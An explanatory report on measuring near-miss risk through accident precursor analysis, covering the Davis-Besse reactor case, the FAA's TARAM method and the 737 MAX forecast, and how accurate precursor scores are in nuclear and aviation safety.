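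The 2005 analysis includes a case that the NRC describes as comparable to the decision to let the plant run. This case covers only nozzle cracking over six weeks, and its best estimate is 6 in a million, with a range of 2 to 8 in a million. The 2001 figure was therefore about right for nozzle cracking, the only danger it covered.

The full score for the year is a thousand times higher. Counting a year instead of six weeks accounts for a factor of about 8, including the cavity for about 12, and including the sump and pumps for another 10. None of the NRC's cases includes the cavity during the last six weeks, when it was probably largest. The GAO's consultants thought the risk in those weeks was likely unacceptably large.

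### Penalties and the insurance claim

In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever, which FirstEnergy paid. According to The Engineer's *Nuclear fine*, $5 million of this was for restarting the plant in May 2000 and running it without finding and stopping the leak. The rest was for other violations, including giving the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information.

In January 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay a further $28 million to avoid prosecution, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The subsidiary admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC between September and November 2001. During those months the NRC was working on its risk estimate, partly using information from the company. A former employee, David Geisen, later received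 four months of home confinement for misleading the agency about past inspections of the head.

The shutdown had cost FirstEnergy $600 million in repairs and replacement power, according to Insurance Journal (2007). The company claimed $200 million from its insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the dispute went to arbitration. The policy excluded ordinary wear and tear. The subsidiary's president told the NRC that the company had to show that its loss came from a sudden, unforeseeable event, "an event of the moment" (Hagan, 2007, *Response to Demand for Information*).

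The company's own investigation in 2002 had concluded that the nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years and that serious corrosion had begun around 1998. But Exponent, an engineering consultancy that FirstEnergy hired for the arbitration, concluded in December 2006 that the leak had lasted about three years. In Exponent's account, the damage accelerated sharply around October or November 2001, when the growing cavity uncovered a second crack and the leak became eight times as fast. According to Exponent's main conclusions, which an NRC official later forwarded to a colleague in Boland's *Advanced Copy of Exponent Report Summary* (2007), the large cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, and the acceleration was an "event of the moment," the phrase in the policy.

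Exponent had evidence that the 2002 investigators lacked. Government tests on metal from the damaged nozzle showed that cracks grew in it three to four times as fast as the investigators had assumed, and nobody had known about the second crack until 2003. But by Exponent's own account, measurements of crack growth in such metals vary by a factor of about 100. Exponent also had to reconcile its timeline with the rust-colored deposits that staff had seen on the head in 1998 and 2000, and with the rust that had clogged air filters in 1999. It attributed the deposits on the head to older leaks from joints above it. The 2002 investigators had considered those joints and concluded that leaks from them could not have left so much residue.

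The new timeline also weakened the case for the fine that FirstEnergy had already paid. If there was no significant cavity in May 2000, as Exponent concluded, no inspection could have found one before the plant restarted. The NRC asked the company to explain the contradiction. On May 2, 2007, FirstEnergy replied that Exponent's account of the timing was more accurate. On June 13, Hagan wrote that the company stood by its own investigation and that proper inspections would have caught the leak before the 2000 shutdown.

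Faster damage might also have raised or lowered the NRC's estimate of 0.006. A cavity that formed late would have left the head strong for most of the year, which lowers the risk, but one that grew quickly would have been more likely to burst before anyone found it. The NRC had written in 2005 that further research on corrosion was unlikely to change its conclusions much.

Exponent may have been right about some of this, but its report is a reason to be cautious about estimates commissioned for a lawsuit. The policy's wording determined which answer was worth $200 million, and the data were scattered enough to support more than one. If damages depended on the probability of a catastrophe, both sides would have the same incentive to find experts whose assumptions suited them. The NRC had a reputation to protect because it had let the plant keep running, but it had no money at stake in the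 score, and it showed how the result changed with its assumptions. FirstEnergy dropped its insurance claim in December 2007, after a year of arbitration, so the arbitrators never decided which timeline was right.

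## How is a near-miss measured where no full model of the system exists?

The NRC could score Davis-Besse because it already had a model of the plant. Most regulators and companies have no comparable model of the systems they oversee or run, so they work from a generic model, a short chain of events, or a list of safeguards. The table orders five of these methods by how much the analyst must know about the system.

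| Method | What the analyst needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reactor models, from the Swiss university ETH Zurich | A standard model of that type of reactor, and the plant's main differences from it | A probability of core damage |
| Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A chain of events leading to a crash, with a probability for each | A probability of a crash, and a forecast of crashes and deaths |
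| Accident precursor analysis, from NASA | Engineers who understand how the fault could recur in a worse form | A ranking, then a probability for the few faults that get a full analysis |
| European Risk Classification Scheme | Which safeguards failed and which were left | A ranking |
| Downward counterfactual analysis, from the risk analyst Gordon Woo | A detailed account of the event | Scenarios, with probabilities only if there is a simulation |

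### One model for many reactors

*Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) presents one model for each of the two main types of water-cooled reactor: pressurized-water reactors, where high pressure stops the water in the core from boiling, and boiling-water reactors, where the water boils and the steam drives the turbine. The two models contain 20 event trees and 152 fault trees, and most of their equipment failure rates are US averages. The smallest unit is usually a train, meaning a complete line of equipment such as a pump with its power and cooling. The models don't represent individual parts.

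To score an incident, the analyst picks the model for that type of reactor and adapts it to the plant. If the plant lacks one of the systems in the model, the analyst marks that system as failed. The analyst then enters the upset and the failures much as the NRC's analysts do. The analyst counts repairs or backup connections only if the incident report mentions them. The models don't include earthquakes, but an analyst can enter the damage an earthquake did, such as a broken pipe and a dead generator.

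If one train fails for a reason that could also have disabled the others, Ayoub and colleagues assume a 2 to 20 percent chance that it disables them all. Their method is deliberately pessimistic. The equivalent figure in the NRC's example with three generators was about 0.4 percent.

In one of their examples, a pressurized-water reactor has three pumps for auxiliary feedwater, and one is out of action for a month. The calculated rate of core damage rises from 39 to 74 in a million per year, so the fault adds:

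ΔCDP = (0.000074 − 0.000039) × 1/12 ≈ 0.000003

This is just enough to count as a precursor under the NRC's threshold of 1 in 1 million. In the other example, a boiling-water reactor loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails. The CCDP is 0.0013, which the NRC would call significant.

They also estimate the chance of a large early release of radioactivity as one-tenth of the chance of core damage. If the incident itself disabled or bypassed the containment, they use the full chance of core damage. The one-tenth rule is crude, but it brings the estimate closer to harm outside the plant, which the NRC's score leaves out.

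To check the models, Ayoub and colleagues compared the models' ordinary rates of core damage with published studies. For a pressurized-water reactor built by Westinghouse, the model's average is 39 in a million per year, with a 90 percent range of 17 to 70. This agrees well with studies of three Westinghouse plants and one generic reactor, which gave 20 to 57. Ayoub and colleagues also report good agreement for boiling-water reactors, but two of the three published figures are below the model's range of 18 to 43 in a million. The figure for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, 4.5 in a million, is less than a sixth of the model's average.

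These comparisons cover only ordinary risk. The paper does not compare scores for the same incident, and a generic model that is accurate for the average plant could still be wrong about an incident that depended on one plant's peculiarities. At Davis-Besse, for example, an analyst would have had to know about the flaw in the high-pressure pumps and enter it by hand. Ayoub and colleagues describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates. But the models are public and treat every plant alike, so an outsider can score an incident without access to the plant's own model. In 2021 the team was using them to score about 1,000 incidents from around the world.

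### The FAA's method for airliners

Until 2011 the FAA had no formal method for assessing most safety problems in airliners already in service, and its engineers relied mainly on their own judgment, according to the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. Unlike the NRC's method, the one the FAA introduced that year is meant to estimate how many people a fault will kill, across all the airplanes that have it, if nobody is required to fix it.

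The engineer starts with the fault and works forward to an outcome that can kill people, such as a crash. The FAA calls this sequence a causal chain. The engineer estimates the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiplies these to get the conditional probability that the fault leads to the outcome. The chain can stop at the first outcome whose death rate is known. If a broken strut makes the landing gear collapse, for example, the engineer can look up what share of people have died in past collapses, and doesn't need to work out the chance of a fire afterwards.

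The formula in the 2025 draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* is a single multiplication (the FAA writes Σ where N appears here):

Expected deaths = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO

The FAA illustrates the method with an invented incident. A capacitor in an airliner's entertainment system short-circuits, gives off smoke and sparks, and burns through a case meant to contain any fire. The airline fleet has had eight other short circuits of this kind, but none burned through the case.

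| Input | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| F | Frequency of the fault per flight hour | 9 in 8.64 million, or 0.00000104 |
| U | Hours each airplane flies per day | 2.1 |
| N | Average number of airplanes affected | 335 |
| T | Days until the last one retires | 12,053 |
| CP | Conditional probability that the fault leads to a crash | 0.005 |
| FIR | Fatal injury ratio, the share of those on board who die in such a crash | 0.68 |
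| EO | Exposed occupants, the number of people on board | 78 |

The first four inputs give about 8.8 future short circuits. The conditional probability comes from three steps. One short circuit in 9 burned through the case, the engineer assumes that 1 burn-through in 20 starts an uncontrolled fire, and 9 such fires in 10 bring the airplane down:

CP = 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.005

The expected totals for the fleet are therefore about 0.044 crashes and 2.3 deaths. For airplanes with at least 150 people on board, the FAA's guideline for action is 3 expected deaths. For smaller airplanes like this one, the FAA leaves out the number of people and multiplies the expected crashes by the fatal injury ratio. The result here, 0.03, is above the guideline of 0.02, so the fault appears to need a mandatory fix. A review board makes the final decision and can consider other factors.

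If a fault has never occurred, engineers can estimate its frequency by dividing 0.693 by the hours flown. At that rate, there would have been an even chance of seeing no cases so far. For faults that become more likely with age, such as metal fatigue, they replace the first four inputs with a forecast of how many airplanes will develop the fault, multiplied by the chance that nobody notices it in time.

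The chance of a crash in the example incident was higher than 0.005. The case had already burned through, so only two steps remained, and the chance was 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.045, or about 1 in 22. The FAA doesn't calculate this figure, because it is deciding what to do about the whole fleet. But the figure is equivalent to the NRC's CCDP, and anyone who has the chain can calculate it.

Both probabilities depend on the 1 in 20 figure, which the engineer chose after talking to senior colleagues. If that figure were less than about 1 in 30, the fleet's risk would be below the guideline. The FAA's worksheet for the example lists this step as 1 in 4, although the result uses 1 in 20. Using 1 in 4 would make the risk five times as high.

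The FAA tells engineers to check their figures against history, but here that would not show which estimate is right. Nine short circuits, each with a 0.005 chance of a crash, should have produced 0.045 crashes so far, or about 0.2 with 1 in 4 for the fire. There were none, which is unsurprising under either estimate.

### The 737 MAX forecast

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. A new flight control system called MCAS had pushed the nose down, apparently because of faulty sensor data. On November 7 the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to regain control if the nose pitched down in this way. FlightGlobal reported that the order did not mention MCAS.

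On December 3 the FAA completed a risk analysis using this method. It forecast 15.4 further crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if the flight control system was not fixed, according to The Columbian. The analysts assumed that 4,800 of the airplanes would eventually fly and that 1 percent of crews would fail to carry out the new instructions. The FAA let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA completed another analysis on March 12 and grounded the airplane the next day.

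The December forecast was hundreds of times the level at which the FAA normally requires a fix. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, said the forecast was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix the system. Boeing said that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that the timetable followed the established process. So officials had a forecast of 15 crashes and judged the risk acceptable for the months a fix would take.

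The forecast of 15.4 crashes averages one every two or three years if the fleet flies for 30 to 40 years. But the early years should have had far fewer, because Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of the 4,800 airplanes by March 2019. If each airplane flies for 30 years, the forecast works out to one crash for about every 9,400 years of flying by a single airplane. At that rate, the chance of a crash in the 14 weeks between the analysis and the Ethiopian accident was only about 1 percent. The forecast was probably too low, though the FAA may have been very unlucky.

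The assumption about the crews is an obvious one to question. By December 2018, two crews had met the fault. One was the Lion Air crew that crashed, and the other had flown the same airplane the night before, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The FAA was assuming that its instructions would reduce the crash rate from this 1 in 2 to 1 in 100. If they had reduced it only to 1 in 10, the same formula would have forecast 154 crashes.

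### What the National Academies found

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of the method. The FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 analysis with the reviewers, so the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) covers the method in general.

The National Academies' most important criticism concerns how the FAA estimates the conditional probability that a given fault leads to a crash. Airliners crash so rarely that there is often little data on this. The FAA's engineers were allowed to fill the gap with the fault trees that manufacturers prepare when they certify an airplane, but the National Academies concluded from the FAA's presentations that the engineers mainly used engineering judgment.

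Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, said this method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative." Jones described a different case to The Columbian, which required the probability that pilots would respond wrongly to a failure. Jones asked several FAA pilots, whose estimates varied hugely, and settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable average. Another choice could have changed the outcome significantly.

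The committee also found no proper way to estimate how reliably pilots, cabin crew and mechanics would do what the calculation assumed, although nuclear regulators and NASA have methods for this. The FAA did consider common-cause failures, but only as a yes-or-no question for the review board, without estimating their probability. If a single shared cause could bring down an airplane, the board could declare the fault unsafe whatever the calculated risk, which is a sensible precaution for a regulator.

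Officials compared a single best estimate with the guideline, according to the National Academies. Analysts sometimes varied one input to see how much the result changed, but did not calculate the combined effect of all the uncertain inputs. They usually could not check a forecast against experience, because either the airplane was new or the fault was rare. The FAA had only one recognized expert in the method and no documented process for independent review of the results.

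The committee made 13 recommendations, with deadlines of 6 to 18 months. In March 2025 the FAA published the draft handbook for comment, along with a draft policy statement, according to Dickstein's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The old handbook had no guidance on uncertainty. In the draft, the FAA recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values when an input rests on judgment, especially if the uncertainty is high or many people could die. It advises engineers to vary only one or two inputs, because setting them all high at once would exaggerate the danger. This is less than the full uncertainty analysis the committee wanted.

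The draft also still allows engineering judgment as a last resort for estimating conditional probabilities, and it has no procedure for calculating the probability of crew errors or common-cause failures. When the steps in a chain are not independent, the draft suggests that engineers consider consulting a specialist office. An engineer following the draft could still assume that 1 percent of crews would fail, though the FAA would now recommend trying other values too.

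A bill that seven senators introduced in June 2025, the *Safe Operations of Shared Airspace Act of 2025*, would go further. It would require the FAA to carry out this analysis after every fatal airliner accident in the United States, even if nobody suspected the design. It would also give the FAA 60 days to designate several experts in the method. In 2022, the National Academies had asked the agency to do this within six months.

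### Methods that mainly rank

NASA's *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (2011) is for spacecraft, which fly too rarely to build up much of a record. Engineers start with an anomaly, meaning anything that did not behave as expected, and consider whether its cause could do more damage next time. The same fault might affect a more important part or occur at a worse moment in the flight. In the case of the foam that hit the space shuttles, engineers would have had to consider a larger piece hitting a more fragile part of the wing. They screen out anomalies with no plausible route to a serious accident and rank the rest by how dangerous they seem. Only the most serious go on to a detailed risk analysis, which can produce a probability, so the others receive only a rank.

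Since 2023, aviation authorities in the European Union have had to classify reported incidents using the European Risk Classification Scheme, which does not require an engineering model. The analyst first decides what kind of accident was most likely to follow, such as a mid-air collision, and how many people it could have killed. This gives a letter for severity. The analyst then goes through a standard list of eight safeguards, each with a fixed weight, including equipment design, the crew's awareness of the situation, warning systems and last-minute recovery. The analyst adds up the weights of the safeguard that stopped the accident and any that were still in reserve, and converts the total to a score from 0 to 9, where 0 means almost no protection was left.

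Suppose a controller's mistake puts two airliners on a collision course. If a cockpit warning prompts the pilots to turn away, the warning system counts toward the score. If the warning fails and the airplanes miss each other by luck, the system doesn't count, and the incident ranks as more dangerous. Corcoran drew the same distinction between a strong barrier and a lucky escape. But the weights are the same for every incident, and their sum isn't the probability that all the safeguards would have failed. An authority can therefore use the scores to decide which incidents to investigate first, but not to estimate that probability.

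Gordon Woo, who worked on catastrophe models for insurers at RMS, recommends a more open-ended exercise in which the analyst takes a real event, changes one detail at a time for the worse, and follows the consequences. Psychologists call these imagined worse outcomes downward counterfactuals. People more often imagine how an event could have turned out better, and Woo argues that this makes them miss warnings. For the Lion Air flight that landed safely, an obvious change is to remove the third pilot. The analyst would then ask what would happen if other crews met the same fault without one. The exercise needs no failure rates, and it could have revealed the danger a day before the first crash.

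In some fields the analyst can also estimate the probability of a worse outcome. Insurers have computer models of hurricanes, so they can take a storm that narrowly missed a city, rerun it thousands of times with small changes to its path, and count how often it hits. *Reimagining History*, a 2017 report that Woo wrote with colleagues for the insurance market Lloyd's, applies this approach to past disasters and near-misses. The probability depends on how far the analyst lets the storm's path vary, which can be based on decades of records of real storms. Without such a simulation and such records, the analyst can describe a worse outcome in detail but cannot count how often it would have happened.

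## How accurate are precursor estimates?

A precursor score can be accurate in three ways. It can rank incidents correctly, with the worst near-misses scoring highest. It can be right to within a factor of ten. Or it can be correct as a probability, so that a score of 0.006 means a 6 in 1,000 chance. A regulator deciding which incidents to investigate needs only the ranking, but a court that set damages in proportion to the probability would need an accurate probability.

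Analysts can test the ranking of incidents by having two teams score them separately. They can test the order of magnitude by adding up the scores of many incidents and comparing the total with the number of accidents. No similar test works for a single incident. Engineers could test the pumps at Davis-Besse, but they could not repeat the year many times to count how often an accident followed. The plant had no accident, which was the likely outcome whether the true probability was 0.0006, 0.006 or 0.06.

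Totals are also a weak test when the scores are small. The ten US precursors of 2024 each scored between 1 and 10 in a million, so together they come to at most 1 in 10,000. If every score were a hundred times too low, the expected number of accidents would still be at most 1 in 100, and the NRC would learn almost nothing from a year without one about whether the scores were accurate. The 1970s offer a better test, because the scores were much higher and one core melted.

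### The 1982 estimate and the industry's reply

The program's first results came out in June 1982 in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 through 1979, examined 529 closely, and classed 169 as precursors, of which 52 had scores of roughly 1 in 1,000 or more. From the scores they estimated that severe core damage had occurred in US reactors at a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That was 34 to 90 times the rate of core melt estimated in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, which was about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, or 0.05 per 1,000.

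The top of the range is easy to reproduce. The scores of the 52 leading precursors add up to 1.94, and US reactors had run for 432 reactor-years:

1.94 / 432 ≈ 0.0045

Three Mile Island counts as 1 in this sum because its core was damaged. The Browns Ferry fire adds 0.39 and Rancho Seco adds 0.25. The other 49 incidents together add 0.3.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, published a rebuttal in September 1982 concluding that the estimate was thirty times too high. Minogue (1983), who directed the NRC's research office, summarized the dispute for the agency in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 Accident Sequence Precursor Program*. INPO argued that the study's event trees did not match the plants' real equipment, that the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising, and that some of the failures were irrelevant. INPO also made two changes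 to the estimate that were unrelated to how serious each incident was. It counted reactor operation into 1982 without adding any precursors from after 1979, and it allowed for the expected benefit of repairs made since the accidents.

Those two changes must explain much of the factor of thirty. Three Mile Island alone gives a rate of 1 accident in 432 reactor-years, or 2.3 per 1,000. Setting every other score to zero would therefore only have halved the study's highest figure, and INPO could get much lower only by discounting an accident that had happened.

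That is reasonable in a forecast, since the plants had changed, but not in a description of the 1970s. If the *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate had been right for those years, the chance of at least one core melting in 432 reactor-years would have been about 2 percent. Minarick and Kukielka expected the changes made after Three Mile Island to reduce their estimate considerably. The preface to their study warned that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

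US reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without damaging another core. The 1982 rate implied about 7 to 18 more accidents over that time and INPO's rate implied fewer than one, so INPO's rate was much closer to what happened. The record shows that the 1982 rate did not last, but it is statistically compatible with any rate up to about 0.75 per 1,000 reactor-years, which is five times INPO's highest figure.

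The program's own estimate fell quickly too. A follow-up study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984), estimated a rate of 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1980 and 1981, compared with 2.3 for 1969 to 1979 when recalculated in the same way. Precursors were about as frequent as before but less serious. Cottrell and colleagues thought the uncertainty was so large that readers should trust only the direction of the change.

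The overall rate of core damage was the program's best-known result, but Minogue considered it the least reliable. He compared it with the average of the PRAs published by then, about 0.3 per 1,000, and judged the two consistent if the three worst incidents were left out. Leaving them out lowers the 1982 figure to about 0.7 per 1,000, but it assumes that the repairs had worked, which nobody could know in 1983.

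### Two teams score the same incidents

INPO had also rescored most of the 52 incidents, so two expert teams can be compared incident by incident. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) set the two lists side by side in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*. They were a separate team from Minarick and Kukielka but worked for the contractor that had employed them, Science Applications.

INPO's score was lower than the original for all but one of the 47 near-misses that both teams scored. In the median case, the original score was about 20 times INPO's, and in 29 cases the two scores differed by more than a factor of ten. The real gaps may be wider because INPO gave its scores as upper limits. For Rancho Seco, the original score was 0.25 and INPO's was less than 0.0004.

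The teams also ranked the incidents differently. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For the 48 incidents on both lists, including Three Mile Island, it is about 0.4. Rancho Seco was third on Minarick and Kukielka's list but sixteenth on INPO's, and INPO gave its second-highest score to an incident that Minarick and Kukielka had ranked 44th.

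This comparison makes the method look slightly worse than it is, because all 52 incidents had already been selected from 19,400 reports. Two teams can disagree about the order of the top 52 and still agree that they belong near the top. INPO classed 14 of them as not significant, so it accepted the other 38.

The Browns Ferry fire shows how two competent teams could produce risk estimates that differ by a factor of 100. After the fire, three functions protected the reactor from core damage.

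| What had to fail | Probability in the 1982 study | Probability in INPO's review |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the reactor's pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure cooling | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Resulting score | 0.39 | less than 0.0036 |

Most of the gap comes from the first row. The fire disabled the main high-pressure systems, so Minarick and Kukielka treated their function as lost. But a small pump that normally serves the control rods kept running throughout the fire, supplying about 100 gallons of water a minute. Forty minutes after shutdown, the core needed about 218 gallons a minute. According to Basin and colleagues, the operators could have raised the flow to about 225 gallons a minute by opening one more valve, but they never did. INPO gave credit for this pump and for repairs under way on other systems.

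Both teams knew what had happened at the plant, but they disagreed about what the operators would have done in a worse fire, which no inspection of the plant could have settled. The NRC's current rule lets analysts count a backup only if procedures and training for it already exist. Applying that rule would narrow the disagreement by setting a common convention, but it would not show which probability was right. The NRC still lists the fire at 0.4.

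Basin and colleagues concluded that the method gave a reasonable ranking, though INPO's different ranking might be equally valid. They suggested reading a score as a rough measure of the "distance" to core damage at the time, rather than as an accurate probability.

Better data sometimes brought the two sides closer. The 1982 study estimated that auxiliary feedwater fails 1.1 times in 1,000 when a plant needs it, and INPO put the figure at about 0.2. In 1984 Cottrell and colleagues went back to the record and found eight failures in about 7,862 demands, which is 1 in 1,000. They then weighted each failure by the chance that operators could not have fixed it in time, from 0.58 for the hardest repairs to 0.04 for the easiest. The eight failures shrank to the equivalent of 2.14:

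2.14 / 7,862 ≈ 0.00027

This is close to INPO's figure. But the weights, which reduced the failure rate to about a quarter, came from engineering judgment.

### Why adding up the scores can mislead

If ten incidents each had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming a disaster, one disaster is the expected number among them. This holds even if the incidents are connected. Dividing the sum of the scores by the operating time gives an estimate of the accident rate:

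Accident rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Here each p is the score of one incident and T is the number of reactor-years.

The chemical tank from the first section shows why a precursor estimate can be more precise than a count of accidents. On average, 1,000 overheatings should produce one disaster, but there is a 37 percent chance of none. In the same 1,000 overheatings, the cooling and the relief line should fail together 10 times, give or take 3. Multiplying by the spray's 1 in 10 chance of failing gives an estimate of 1 disaster, give or take 0.3. An analyst who only counted disasters would need 10,000 overheatings to be as precise. But if the spray really fails 4 times in 10, the precursor estimate will be a quarter of the true figure, no matter how many overheatings it is based on.

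The sum can also be too high. The NRC's rule treats failures as fixed and successes as matters of chance, and applying it to all 1,000 overheatings gives an overestimate.

| What failed | Times in 1,000 | Score for each | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| The cooling | 90 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| The cooling and the relief line | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| All three safeguards | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
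| Total | 1,000 | | 3.7 |

The true expected number is 1, so the total is 3.7 times too high, even though every score follows the rule. The score goes up each time a safeguard fails but does not come down when one works. A threshold that drops the first row still leaves a total of 2.8.

Basin and colleagues report that INPO raised this problem in 1982, when it objected to adding actual failures to the chances of failure calculated for incidents in which the safeguards had worked. The tank's figures support the objection. An analyst can avoid the error by scoring every incident at the same stage, for example by giving 0.1 to each of the 10 overheatings in which the cooling and relief line failed, including the one that ended in disaster. Basin and colleagues mention a similar option for Three Mile Island, treating only the first part of the accident as having happened and the rest as a matter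 of chance.

Long-lasting faults can also cause double counting. Suppose a generator is broken for three months and the plant loses outside power during that time. The generator's ΔCDP covers the power losses that might have happened in those months, and the CCDP covers the one that did happen, so adding them counts some of the same risk twice. Cottrell and colleagues therefore added up only the incidents that included an initiating event.

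Statisticians have proposed other formulas for estimating an accident rate from precursors. Bier and Yi (1995) compared several of them by simulation in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true accident rate and can measure each formula's error, which is impossible with real plants.

Analysts cannot count incidents that nobody reports, whatever formula they use. In the early 1980s, nuclear plant owners generally did not have to report a loss of main feedwater, which happened more than once a year at some plants, so Cottrell and colleagues had to add an estimate for these events. Voluntary reporting makes the problem worse. According to Tamuz, the number of reports pilots send to the Aviation Safety Reporting System changes with their incentives to report, so a rise may not mean that flying has become more dangerous.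 Automatic monitoring gives more reliable counts but reveals less about causes.

Overlooking common-cause failures, by contrast, makes the sum too low. Cottrell and colleagues give the example of a badly trained maintenance team that looks after two systems.

### What the models leave out

A precursor score depends on the chance that an incident will keep getting worse. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) argues that PRA has underestimated this chance. The paper takes 99 nuclear incidents from 1952 to 2009 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage, and compares the losses with a prediction based on PRAs from the 1970s. Incidents costing more than $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as predicted.

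They explain the gap with a simple model. An incident starts with a certain amount of damage and has a fixed chance, β, of escalating to another step. If it does, the damage added at each step is larger than at the last by a fixed factor, Λ. The chance that the total reaches s times the initial damage is then:

(1 + s(Λ − 1)/Λ)^(ln β / ln Λ)

The predictions fit a β of 0.90 and a Λ of 1.05, while the recorded losses fit 0.95 and 1.10. The table uses the formula to show how much each difference matters for an incident whose damage grows a thousandfold.

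| Chance of escalating at each step (β) | Growth in damage per step (Λ) | Chance of reaching 1,000 times the initial damage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.05 | 0.02% |
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.7% |
| 95% | 1.10 | 9% |

Raising only the chance of escalation makes such an incident about 70 times as likely, and raising both makes it almost 400 times as likely. The higher chance of escalation halves the chance that an incident stops at any given step, from 10 percent to 5 percent, though Sornette and colleagues describe the error as an underestimate of "just 5%." Errors also multiply over fewer steps. If each of the tank's three safeguards fails 2 times in 10 instead of 1, disaster becomes eight times as likely.

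The records also suggest that the industry has improved more at preventing incidents than at stopping them once they start. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the number of incidents fell from 3.6 a year to just over 2, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the share that became very costly.

This finding is uncertain. The incidents come from a list that one researcher compiled from archives and news reports, and they include many kinds of nuclear facility. Sornette and colleagues say the list is not reliable enough to base policy on. Their model shows only that small errors at each step could produce a gap of this size, and other errors could produce it too.

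They also compare PRA's predictions with the worldwide count of accidents. Over 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation, there had been 3 to 5 core-damage accidents, depending on whether the three reactors at Fukushima in Japan count as one accident or three. At 1 accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the pessimistic end of the usual PRA range, about one was expected. Even if exactly one was expected, there was an 8 percent chance of three or more, so the count is weak evidence that PRA underestimates the risk. The record for large releases of radioactivity looks worse for PRA, with 2 to 4 releases where it implied about 0.1. But one of them was at Chernobyl, whose Soviet-designed reactor was unlike the light-water reactors that the predictions covered, and a single tsunami caused the rest at Fukushima.

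That tsunami exposed an omission in PRA, which, according to Sornette and colleagues, normally considers one reactor at a time and assumes that its surroundings are in good order. PRA also leaves out sabotage, because it covers only unintentional failures. A danger missing from the model adds nothing to an incident's score, however large the danger is.

Precursor estimates are also weak on human actions. Human error played a part in about 38 percent of the 52 leading precursors in the 1982 study. Minogue thought that PRA could have predicted the equipment failures at Three Mile Island, but that it was poor at modeling operators who take a wrong action, as opposed to failing to take the right one. He also thought that Rancho Seco, where the reactor cooled down too quickly, was arguably a new type of accident that no PRA had covered.

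Precursors are useful for finding such gaps. About 47 percent of the 1980–81 estimate for pressurized-water reactors came from sequences that did not fit easily into the standard event trees. By 1999, one of the program's stated purposes was to provide "a partial check" on the accident scenarios that PRA predicts (NRC 1999). The check can only be partial because the NRC now calculates the scores with its own PRA models, so an error in a safeguard's failure rate affects both the prediction and the score.

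### A few incidents carry most of the risk

A few incidents account for most of the total risk. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, calculates that 2 of the 74 US precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65 percent of the risk from all of them. In the 1970s, Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco made up about 85 percent of the total for the 52 leading precursors.

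Errors in the scores therefore do not average out over a large number of incidents. If the two largest scores from the past decade were both twice as high as they should be, correcting them would cut the total by about a third. Correcting the same error in all of the other 72 would cut it by only about a sixth. The NRC does best to focus on the top few scores, but those tend to come from unusual combinations of failures, for which there is the least data. At Davis-Besse, changing one assumption at a time gave scores from 0.002 to 0.03.

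The concentration of risk in a few incidents also makes trends hard to detect. Hunter reports no statistically significant trend in the total risk from precursors over the decade, but two incidents contributed most of that total, so the risk could have changed substantially without producing a significant trend. The number of precursors is steadier from year to year, but counting them gives an incident that scored 1 in a million the same weight as one that scored a hundred times higher.

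### Judgment without a calculation

Errors this large can make an expert's unaided opinion seem just as good as a model's estimate, and experts do notice dangers that no model has flagged. Analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System, mostly retired pilots and air traffic controllers, saw from reports that skilled pilots had nearly lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s while following at the approved distance. But the warning did not reach the right officials at the FAA, who took no action until such turbulence had contributed to several accidents, as Tamuz describes.

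People without a calculation also tend to rely on categories, and a dangerous event may not fit any of them. Tamuz describes a near-collision between two aircraft over New York's La Guardia Airport that controllers did not report because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. She calls this defining a danger away. In one Australian hospital study, a nurse could do the same by interpreting a potentially harmful mistake as something that did not need reporting.

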